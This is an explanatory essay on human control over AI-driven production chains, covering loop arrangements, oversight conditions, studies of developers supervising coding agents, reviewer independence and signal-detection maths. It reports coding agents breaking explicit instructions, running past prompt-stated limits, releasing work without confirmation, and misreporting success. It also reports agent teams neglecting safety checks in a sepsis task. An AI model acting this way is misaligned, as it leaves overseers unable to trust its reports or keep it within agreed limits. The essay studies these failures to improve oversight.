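# The human steerer principle and human control over AI-driven production chains

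## What it means for a person to steer machine production

The human steerer principle is the view that even when machines do most of the making, people should set the direction, judge and select what comes out, decide what it means and answer for it. A human steerer is a person who does those jobs without doing most of the making. The phrase is uncommon and has no established author. Much the same idea is better known as "human in the loop", "human in command" or, among philosophers, "meaningful human control", which roughly requires that a system respond to human reasons and that someone who understood it can answer for what it does.

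One example of machine production is a news channel that Mirage, a New York company that sells AI video tools, ran on the social network X for twenty-four hours in the summer of 2026. AI models generated the anchors, voices, graphics and interview guests, and Anthropic's Claude models managed the process. The channel aired more than 100 segments, and running all the models cost about $50,000. The facts came from working journalists, whose footage and reporting Mirage licensed from a newswire. Mirage built each script around that footage, matching every line to a shot. Avatars then delivered the script, software added tickers and quote cards, and automatic checks screened for frozen frames, out-of-sync sound and footage without the right licence.

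A production chain is a sequence of steps from a first request to a released product. Each step uses the output of the one before, so mistakes carry forward. If a script contains the wrong name, the anchor says it and the caption then repeats it. None of the automatic checks that Mirage lists would stop this error. A frozen-frame detector, for example, doesn't check whether a person is named correctly.

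Mirage relied on its staff to catch that sort of mistake. Konrad (2026), whose avatar was a guest on the show, reported in *I Went On An AI Show* that staff reviewed the draft scripts, were surprised at how many errors they found, and corrected all but two. One of the remaining errors captioned a woman at a protest as the President of the United States, and the other gave a retired shepherd-turned-astronomer someone else's name. Mirage says it corrected both publicly within the hour. The count of two comes from the company's chief executive and can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

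Judging means deciding whether a piece of machine output is correct, safe or good enough, as when someone reads a draft script for errors. Curating means choosing among several outputs and arranging the ones worth keeping. Even if ten drafts are all accurate, someone still has to choose between them. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and the creative economy, compares the artist to an editor-in-chief whose staff hand in a thousand variations. The artist rejects 99% of them (an illustrative figure), sends the promising ones back for more work and then places the result in a cultural context.

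That setting is part of another job, assigning meaning, which means deciding what an output stands for, presenting it that way and taking responsibility for it. The same footage of a synthetic anchor could be released as news, satire, a product demonstration or a fraud. Mirage presented its channel as an experiment, put an AI notice on every frame and admitted its errors. *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* (2021) describes something similar in galleries, where a curator chooses the material for printing an AI image and the kind of room to show it in, and those choices become part of what the audience takes from it.

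One person may do several of these jobs in one sitting. Nieman Lab (2024) described a tool at the magazine Newsweek that turns an existing article into a short video script, finds stock pictures and clips, and stitches them together. A human video editor then reviews the transcript, which is judging, and picks additional images, which is curating. The editor also adjusts the final edit, which is strictly a bit of making, so the border between steering and making is not sharp. The Newsweek editor is not a rare case, as *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, reports that about 20% of news practitioners use generative AI for multimedia work, at least experimentally, though it classes AI anchors as an emerging practice.

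Steering machine production means deciding which material to keep, what direction it develops in and how to describe the product on release, whereas making means adding material. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that counting the steps a person performs is a poor way to tell whether they steered. Someone can write many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and make the final selection without ever going beyond the options the system offered. For Cao, authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons shape how the work develops, which includes being able to reject the system's default direction and choose another. This standard is demanding, and many people who make the final selection would not meet it.

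### The steersman and the supervisor

The image of steering is much older than AI. The Greek word for steersman, *kubernetes*, gave "cybernetics" its name. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, notes that André-Marie Ampère used the French form in 1834 for a future art of governance. Norbert Wiener and his colleagues arrived at the word again in 1947 to name the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained that they chose it partly because "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same Greek root, and partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback mechanisms.

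A feedback mechanism compares the motion a person wants with the actual motion, and uses the difference as a new input to reduce that difference. In the steering engine Wiener described, turning the wheel opens steam valves, the steam drives the tiller, and the tiller's movement shuts the valves once the tiller reaches the angle set at the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, more steam enters on the side that pushes it round. The engine detects and corrects errors in the tiller's angle without anyone attending to the tiller.

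The person at the wheel runs a larger loop of the same kind, checking the compass, comparing the heading with the course, and turning the wheel. The engine can hold the tiller at the angle the wheel sets, but someone on the bridge has to choose the course.

Wiener also described how, under certain conditions of delay, too sharp a correction makes the rudder overshoot. The next correction overshoots further the other way, and the mechanism swings wildly until it breaks down. For human steerers, delay can also mean that a correction comes too late. Mirage's corrections came within the hour, but its average viewer watched for about a minute, so most people who saw the wrong caption had probably left before the company fixed it.

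Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, later described an arrangement he called supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and follows the results while the computer does the moment-to-moment work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists Sheridan's five functions for the supervisor, who plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. For a broadcast like Mirage's, planning means settling on four anchors, a full day and licensed facts, and teaching means configuring and prompting the models. Monitoring means watching the stream, intervening means pulling or correcting a bad segment, and learning means noting afterwards, as Mirage did, that the voices sounded too uniform.

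Baum and colleagues think that as machines become more autonomous, more of the steering has to happen before the machines act, in planning and teaching, and afterwards, in learning. People are bad at monitoring for long stretches because their attention drifts and oddities start to look normal. Checking every action also uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. They give the example of a research-group lead whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses most of the benefit.

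They also concede that Sheridan's framework suited physical systems with a clear ground truth, such as a ship, whose crew can measure how far it is off course. No instrument can measure whether a news script is fair, so the person steering it has to supply the standard as well as the correction.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a looser image than Sheridan's. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, observed that technology leaders keep promising humans in the loop without settling who the humans are or what the loop is. The loop is the cycle of steps a system uses to turn inputs into results. The segment with the wrongly captioned protester can illustrate the possible arrangements if we imagine one editor on duty.

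With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person approves. The segment waits in a queue until the editor approves it. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) reports that four Norwegian newsrooms had a similar rule around the country's 2025 election. Their guidelines required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The segment goes out on schedule unless the editor, watching on a monitor, cuts it.

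With the **human out of the loop**, the segment goes out and nobody is in a position to stop it.

With a **human in command**, people decide whether to use a system at all, where and for what purpose. The editor's bosses, for example, would decide whether AI should make segments about protests. The European Commission's summary of its ethics guidelines for AI lists this approach beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop ones, but it works at a different level and can be combined with either. A company can also decide, after careful thought, to run a system that nobody watches.

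*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in" the loop from a person "on" the loop. No output appears without the person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can change or block output that would otherwise appear by default. If the editor falls asleep, nothing airs if she is in the loop, but everything airs, including the mistaken President, if she is on it. A well-known scale of automation that Sheridan co-wrote makes this difference look small by placing "acts if the human approves" at level 5 and "gives the human limited time to veto" at level 6.

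A single chain can mix these arrangements. Mirage's guests approved their talking points in advance, which made each guest a gate for one interview, while the frozen-frame checks were automatic. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether such a car has a human in the loop depends on which step is meant.

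### Causal and normative control

A place in the chain gives a person causal control, which is the ability to intervene and change the result. Normative control also requires them to intervene with knowledge, for good reason and with authority. For example, an editor who clicks "approve" three hundred times a night without reading has complete causal control, since the channel would stop if she stopped approving. On Baum and Laux's account, she is in the loop but provides no oversight.

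They go further and hold that oversight always belongs to the on-the-loop position, because an overseer checks a process from outside it. On this view, an editor who reduces the risk of errors by reading every script carefully holds two roles at once. These roles conflict because the person whose click keeps segments moving is also the person who ought to hold them up. Whether or not we accept the labels, we learn very little about how well people control the chain from knowing their position in it.

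*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective human oversight. Causal power is having an action available that would avert the risk, such as pressing a stop button. Epistemic access is knowing that the risk exists and which action would address it. Self-control is being able to carry out that action, which an exhausted editor in the nineteenth hour may not be able to do. Fitting intentions means wanting to avert the risk, which a bonus for every segment aired would not encourage.

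One of Mirage's two errors is much easier to spot than the other. Most editors could see that a stranger at a protest is not the President, but hardly anyone knows the name of a retired shepherd who took up astronomy, so an editor would have to look it up. Asking the model that wrote the script would help little, because according to Baum and Laux, effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny.

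Authority is not on that list of four. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems, adds it through a simple ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability, authority and responsibility have no units of measurement, but their ordering is still useful for finding faults. A night editor who will take the blame for a false caption, yet needs a manager's permission to cut the feed, has more responsibility than authority. If she has permission but no stop button, her authority exceeds her ability. The paper treats responsibility as something only humans can hold, so the machine cannot take on any of hers.

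A person can also exercise good control without leaving a trace. An editor who watches an accurate segment and lets it run changes nothing, though she would have cut it if it had been wrong. The broadcast log would look the same if she had not been watching.

This makes it hard to find out whether people can do the job well, which means catching errors, picking the better outputs and knowing enough to answer for them. It is also uncertain whether they will keep being allowed to do it, since every gate takes time and money, and whoever runs the chain can often remove it.

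## Where people can intervene along a production chain

A person can intervene in a production chain at seven points: when stating the goal, setting limits, agreeing a plan, watching the work, reviewing the result, releasing it and correcting it afterwards. Software is the best-studied case, because many developers now hand whole tasks to AI coding agents and researchers have watched them do it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) explains that a coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action until the task ends.

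In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used such agents at work, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found four kinds of oversight: developers configured the agent before giving it a task, drafted a plan with it, watched it run, and checked its output. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. From the drawings and observations, the researchers turned Sheridan's five functions into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the files that guide the agent next time.

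The studies' methods partly shaped both lists. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what people did before, during and after a run, and Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew anything. The participants still departed from the framework. Sheridan's supervisor first plans and then teaches the machine the plan, whereas these developers wrote a plan in ordinary language and the agent acted on it directly. They taught the agent later, through a follow-up prompt when something was wrong.

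*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a developer who asked for pagination, wanting numbered pages, and got an endlessly scrolling list from the agent. To show how the seven points differ, the last column below describes how someone could catch this mistake at each one.

| Point | What the person sees | What they can change | Fixing the endless scroll here |
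|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Only their own intention | Anything | One more sentence in the request |
| Setting limits | Failures they can foresee | What the agent may touch, run or spend | Unlikely, since scrolling breaks no limit |
| Agreeing a plan | The intended steps, in outline | Approach and scope | One line of the plan |
| Watching the work | Commands, file changes, displayed reasoning | Whether the agent carries on | Stop, rewrite the prompt, start again |
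| Reviewing the result | The code, the tests, the working page | Accept, send back or fix by hand | Another round of work and another review |
| Releasing it | Perhaps only a summary and test results | Whether and when users get it | A delayed launch |
| Correcting it afterwards | Complaints, logs, damage | The next version and the next run | Repairs to a live page and to anything built on it |

The costs are illustrative. None of these studies followed one mistake down the chain and priced it at each step.

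### Before the agent starts

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. They kept 16,118 such episodes. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something important. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of requesting a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may produce something that amounts to "X, Y, T", when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

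Nobody can specify everything in advance. Developers often don't know how much detail an agent needs, and one complained of having to specify the programming language when it seemed obvious. Many people also find out what they want by looking at a first version, so they state the goal several times. Every later point in the chain gives them another chance to restate it.

Limits can prevent mistakes that people foresee. A developer can list files the agent must never delete, run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do little harm), or write standing instructions into the project. Limits stated in words are much weaker than limits enforced by software. Breaking an explicit instruction was the most common problem that Tang and colleagues found, at 38% of episodes overall and 49% in command-line sessions, where agents tend to get broader tasks. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*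 (2026) mentions agent loops that overran limits stated only in the prompt, including one that ran 67 iterations despite a limit of 30. For the same reason, *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents involving coding agents, distinguishes the boundaries people stated from those the code enforced.

Developers can enforce a boundary with a hook, which is code that runs automatically at a set moment, such as before every command, and can block what follows. Park and colleagues quote a developer on Reddit who noticed that written guidance gets lost as the model's context fills up, whereas a hook "fires every time whether the model thinks it's relevant or not". But a hook only enforces rules that someone thought to write, and the endless scroll would break none of them.

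A developer has a better chance of catching it in the plan. Besides their 19 sessions, Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents and found that developers put a lot of their effort into planning, hoping to supervise less later. Some had the agent interview them about missing details. Others had one model draft the plan and a second criticise it until the two agreed.

People also reject plans far more often than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. A plan at least gives people something to have an opinion about, but the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Most permission requests are probably for routine commands, and someone may reject a plan because they have just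 had a better idea.

Approving a plan still leaves a lot unchecked. A developer who approves a plan that says only "add pagination" can still get the endless scroll. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person looking at a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent calls a tool. According to *Waypoint* (2026), a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses about the existing code, and reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did, and judged the code partly by how good the plan looked.

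### While the agent works

The same developers rarely watched their agents run. Most never looked at the displayed reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers rarely watched because they had already split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. If so, people who give agents longer tasks have more reason to watch.

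Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat different result in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, where 57% of 203 surveyed developers said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. They usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). These are self-reports, and "watching" may cover anything from reading every command to glancing occasionally. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed reported doing other work or watching YouTube while the agent worked.

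Users seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. In the terms of the previous section, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

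Catching a mistake midway saves less than one might expect. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so the only option is to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

Some mistakes leave no trace in the finished code, so a person has to stop them while the agent is working, unless a limit already rules them out. For example, an agent can expose a file of passwords while building a web page that works well, and reading the page's code afterwards won't reveal it. The person needs to intervene when the agent asks for permission.

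Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The rate was 61% among those who read code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with extra safeguards.

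Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without reading them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

### After the work is done

Developers talked with Dhanorkar and colleagues about reviewing more than any other form of oversight. Anyone who opens the page at this point should notice the endless scroll, but other faults are harder to see. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had trouble reviewing large changes or changes spread over several files, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Reviewers can't safely rely on the agent's own account of its work either. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported what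 it had done, typically by announcing success too early.

Correcting an agent's work at this point also creates more reviewing, because fixing one thing may alter others and developers feel they have to reread everything after each round. Understandably, they take shortcuts, such as relying on passing tests instead of reading the code, skimming, and deferring to the agent in areas they don't know well. One interviewee, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that it looked all right.

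*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* follows someone with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a healthcare platform that is in real use. She could not check the code by reading every line, so any control she had over it must have come mostly from other points in the production chain.

Before a release, an error mostly wastes the developer's time, but afterwards it reaches users, so it matters that agents sometimes skip the review before release. Tang and colleagues found cases of an agent finalising a release without confirmation or putting the wrong page on a live site. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

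Others will expect the person who releases the work to understand it, however the law later assigns blame. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he or she approved every line because coworkers make decisions in meetings that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* and warn of "hollow orchestrators", people who approve work they can no longer judge. Such people keep causal control over the release but have lost normative control.

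Most mistakes that developers catch late have minor consequences. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes led only to lost effort and trust, 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 did damage that was hard to reverse. The two kinds of damage differed largely in what they affected. About three quarters of the easily reversed cases affected only the code or the task in hand. Of the 11 cases that were hard to reverse, only one was that limited, while four affected the wider project and five affected something outside it. Developers can restore code from an earlier copy, but they may have no way to recall a release or recover somebody's data.

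These figures probably make the agents look better than they are. The researchers could count only mistakes that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat, and unnoticed mistakes travel furthest along the chain. They also found that 91% of the visible fixes came after the developer pushed back, but some of that result comes from selecting episodes that contained an objection.

After a run, a person can also improve how the next one goes. Troubled sessions were followed by another troubled session on the same project 52% of the time, compared with 34% for clean sessions. Developers on Reddit described keeping a file of the agent's past mistakes for it to read, or turning a review comment they were tired of writing into an automatic check. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes something similar in companies that use AI to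 predict when machines will need maintenance. Specialists there interpret the AI's output together and refine the rules for using it, which Herrmann calls keeping the organisation in the loop.

### Accept or reject

A given tool may not offer all seven points. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that coding agents tend to carry out the whole plan and only then let people accept or reject the result. They would like agents to recognise when a real alternative arises and ask the user to choose then. For the endless scroll, the agent would ask about numbered pages before writing any code.

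This is an argument from a position paper, which includes no count of how many tools work this way. The argument seems too strong as a description of the main products in 2026. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists hooks, permission settings and audit logs in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and other tools, and GitLab lets an organisation set each type of action to allow, ask or deny. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, the major agent platforms have converged on oversight that goes beyond approve-or-reject. Its example is Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it runs.

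However, a control can exist without anyone using it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, and one developer in the earlier interviews had never changed the default settings. Wang and colleagues' claim that the field lacks a principled way for an agent to decide where to stop and ask is better supported. A tool can offer plenty of stops and still put them in the wrong places. The 3% rejection rate for permission requests suggests that many of these requests are not worth a person's attention.

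### Why a third reviewer may add little

If one check is leaky, the natural response is to add more. Suppose three reviewers look at a piece of work in turn and each catches 70% of errors (the number is made up, and real reviewers vary a lot). Suppose also that their misses are independent, so that one reviewer's missing an error tells us nothing about whether the next will miss it. Each reviewer then lets through 30% of the errors that reach them:

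0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Only 2.7% of errors survive. Now suppose that 10% of errors are of a kind that none of the three can see, while each reviewer still catches 70% overall. All of their catches must come from the other 90% of errors. They catch 0.7 ÷ 0.9 of these, or about 78%, and miss about 22%. After three reviews, what survives is the invisible 10% plus what all three missed of the rest:

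0.10 + 0.90 × (0.222)³ ≈ 0.11

So about 11% of errors survive, four times as many as before, even though each reviewer is as good as before. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot lowers this to 10.2%, and adding more can never bring it below 10%. Two fully independent reviewers leave 9%, which is better than any number of reviewers who share the blind spot. Replacing one of the three reviewers with somebody who catches 70% of all errors, including 70% of those the other two can't see, leaves about 4.3%.

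Once a chain has two or three checks, their independence matters more than their number. Checks in a software chain are often less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues point out that when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. If an agent takes pagination to mean endless scrolling, it will build a page that scrolls and write a test that checks for scrolling, and the page will pass. A human reviewer who compares the code with the plan has the same problem if the plan contains the ambiguity.

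A second AI reviewer may not help much if it comes from the same family of models. Models with shared training data can make the same errors, so Choudhuri and colleagues used models from three companies to analyse their survey answers. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the answer more when they agree. This is reasonable to the extent that the two agents fail in different ways.

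Some developers seem to have worked out for themselves that it helps to combine different kinds of checks. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues read, people had models from different providers audit each other's work, or ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity. Some reviewed the work themselves after several rounds of AI review, because they believed people and agents catch different errors. Park and colleagues didn't test whether these habits catch more errors, but checks that catch different errors should catch more together than any one of them would alone.

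### When everyone is responsible

The calculations above are correct only if reviewers work just as hard however many others there are, and they may not. If each of the three relaxes because of the other two and catches only 30% of errors, 34% of errors survive (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is more than the 30% that one careful reviewer working alone would let through. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less responsible for a problem when more people could deal with it.

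In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in AI agents. In their main task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 of them at $4,000 each would bring the average across all 100 to $1,080. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up for savings. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

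With three of the five models, the programs built by teams caught far fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With the other two models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so the results don't show that stronger models generally work worse in teams.

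To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did less of all three. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for these behaviours. This is good evidence that neglect explains most of the gap on the sepsis task, although the model that marked the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. It did have to back every mark with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

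Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The average gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Without the specification, having a safety lead gave uneven results on two of the models. Peer review did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each coder had a dedicated reviewer. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, which makes sense if the problem is that everyone already shares the responsibility.

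Making the manager responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Part of the reason may be that the manager could read the files but not edit them, so it couldn't fix anything directly.

All of this evidence is about AI agents and comes from one company's models. The evidence on people is older and comes from different settings. In a 1968 experiment that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it was over, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were also listening.

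A group of strangers responding to a seizure is very different from a software team with assigned jobs. Code review at Meta is a closer match, and the company took the bystander effect seriously enough to run an experiment on it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how, when a piece of code had no individual reviewer, the system randomly assigned the review to one of the recommended people. This remedy is much the same as having a safety lead. Neither experiment involved people supervising AI agents, so applying the lesson to them is an inference, but the bystander effect would probably also occur in a release that needs three signatures.

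## How people judge machine output, and how often they are right

The hypothetical reviewers in the previous section each caught 70% of errors, but that figure doesn't include how often they objected to sound work. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error but be no help. It is more useful to treat judging as detection, where the reviewer looks for faults among mostly sound outputs and can either miss a fault or raise a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses human oversight this way, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

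Three rates determine the result of a round of review. The **hit rate** is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer flags. The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs the reviewer flags. The **base rate** is the share of outputs that are faulty, which depends on the machine, not the reviewer.

Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The reviewer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

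- Faults caught: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- Faults missed: 100 − 70 = 30
- False alarms: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The reviewer raises 565 flags and is right about 70 of them, or roughly one in eight. Most of the flags are wrong mainly because faults are rare. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate on the sound ones produces 495 false alarms, far more than the 70 faults caught. If 10% of the outputs were faulty, the same reviewer would catch 700 faults, raise 450 false alarms and be right about 61% of the flags. So as a machine gets better, its reviewers' flags become less reliable, even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

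The review still reduces the share of faulty outputs from 1% to 0.3% among those that pass (30 of 9,435). Whether that justifies investigating 495 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed fault does.

A single accuracy score does not show any of this. The reviewer judges 94.75% of the outputs correctly, while someone who approves everything unread judges 99% correctly.

### How suspicious to be

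A reviewer can catch more faults just by flagging more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, therefore separates two things. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The threshold is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer wants before raising a flag. Sensitivity has a standard measure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

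Here z converts a share into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17. The table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only the threshold. It assumes that suspiciousness follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another of the same width for faulty ones.

| The reviewer flags | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
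|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly sure | 34 | 66 | 50 | 41% |
| As in the example | 70 | 30 | 495 | 12% |
| On slight suspicion | 91 | 9 | 1,980 | 4% |

Moving from the top row to the middle one catches 36 more faults and adds 445 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra fault. This is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than 12 times as bad as looking into a false alarm. Moving to the bottom row adds about 71 false alarms per extra fault, which might be worthwhile for drug doses but probably isn't for typos.

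People's thresholds can also shift without anyone choosing it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI system that recommends answers can change how much evidence people want, even when their accuracy looks unchanged. Systems that instead helped people weigh hypotheses left the threshold about the same as it was without AI. A company that measured only accuracy would see no difference between the two designs, even if one let through far more faults.

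### When overruling a machine helps

Many AI rules require that a person be able to overrule the system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk uses. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a human to a decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

Let a person and a machine each answer the same set of cases. Where they agree, it makes no difference whose answer counts. Let D be the share of cases where they disagree, h the share of those disagreements in which the person is right, and m the share in which the machine is right. If the person's answer always wins, then compared with using the machine alone:

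change in accuracy = D × (h − m)

Overruling a machine helps only if the person is right more often than the machine when they disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the person has to be right in more than half of the disagreements. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, and overruling then replaces one mistake with another.

The same expression equals the difference between the person's overall accuracy and the machine's, because the cases where they agree add equally to both scores. Someone who overrules the machine at every disagreement therefore replaces its accuracy with their own. A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve on it, but only by overruling it selectively, when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

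In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that gives an idea of how selective doctors might have to be. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates what Reuters describes as a simulated panel of clinical experts (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The panel chooses questions for the patient and tests to order, and revises its ideas as results come in. In an earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that start with a few sentences about a patient. A separate language model holds the full file and reveals a finding only if the doctor or the AI requests it. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

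According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The AI gets 17 out of 100 hard cases wrong. Even if the physician got all 17 of those right, the physician's other 19 correct answers would be on cases that the AI also got right. That leaves 64 cases where only the AI is right and 17 where only the physician is. If their mistakes were unrelated, the count would be about 53 to 6. A physician who insisted on their own answer at every disagreement would do a lot of harm on cases like these. The gap is smaller for the emergency cases, but even the overlap most favourable to the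 physician gives 53 to 20.

However, the study tested the AI and the physicians separately, so no physician saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to overrule it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a doctor who could never have solved a case might still notice that the AI had overlooked a test result. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would call in, and the simulations did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but as EconoTimes describes it, it will again compare the AI's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

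*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the condition. It reanalyses ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in which people judged things such as skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines, with and without AI advice. The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person's own judgement in about a third of cases, made up of 21% of all cases where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

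Per 100 cases, then, people kept their own answer in about 24 of the 34 disagreements and were right in about 10 of those 24. Across all 34, their final answer was correct in 17 or 18, whereas always accepting the AI's answer would have given them 21. These figures are rough because they are calculated from rounded averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone. On average, though, people overruled the AI too often for overruling to help, even though they were good at resisting its mistakes.

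### Automation bias

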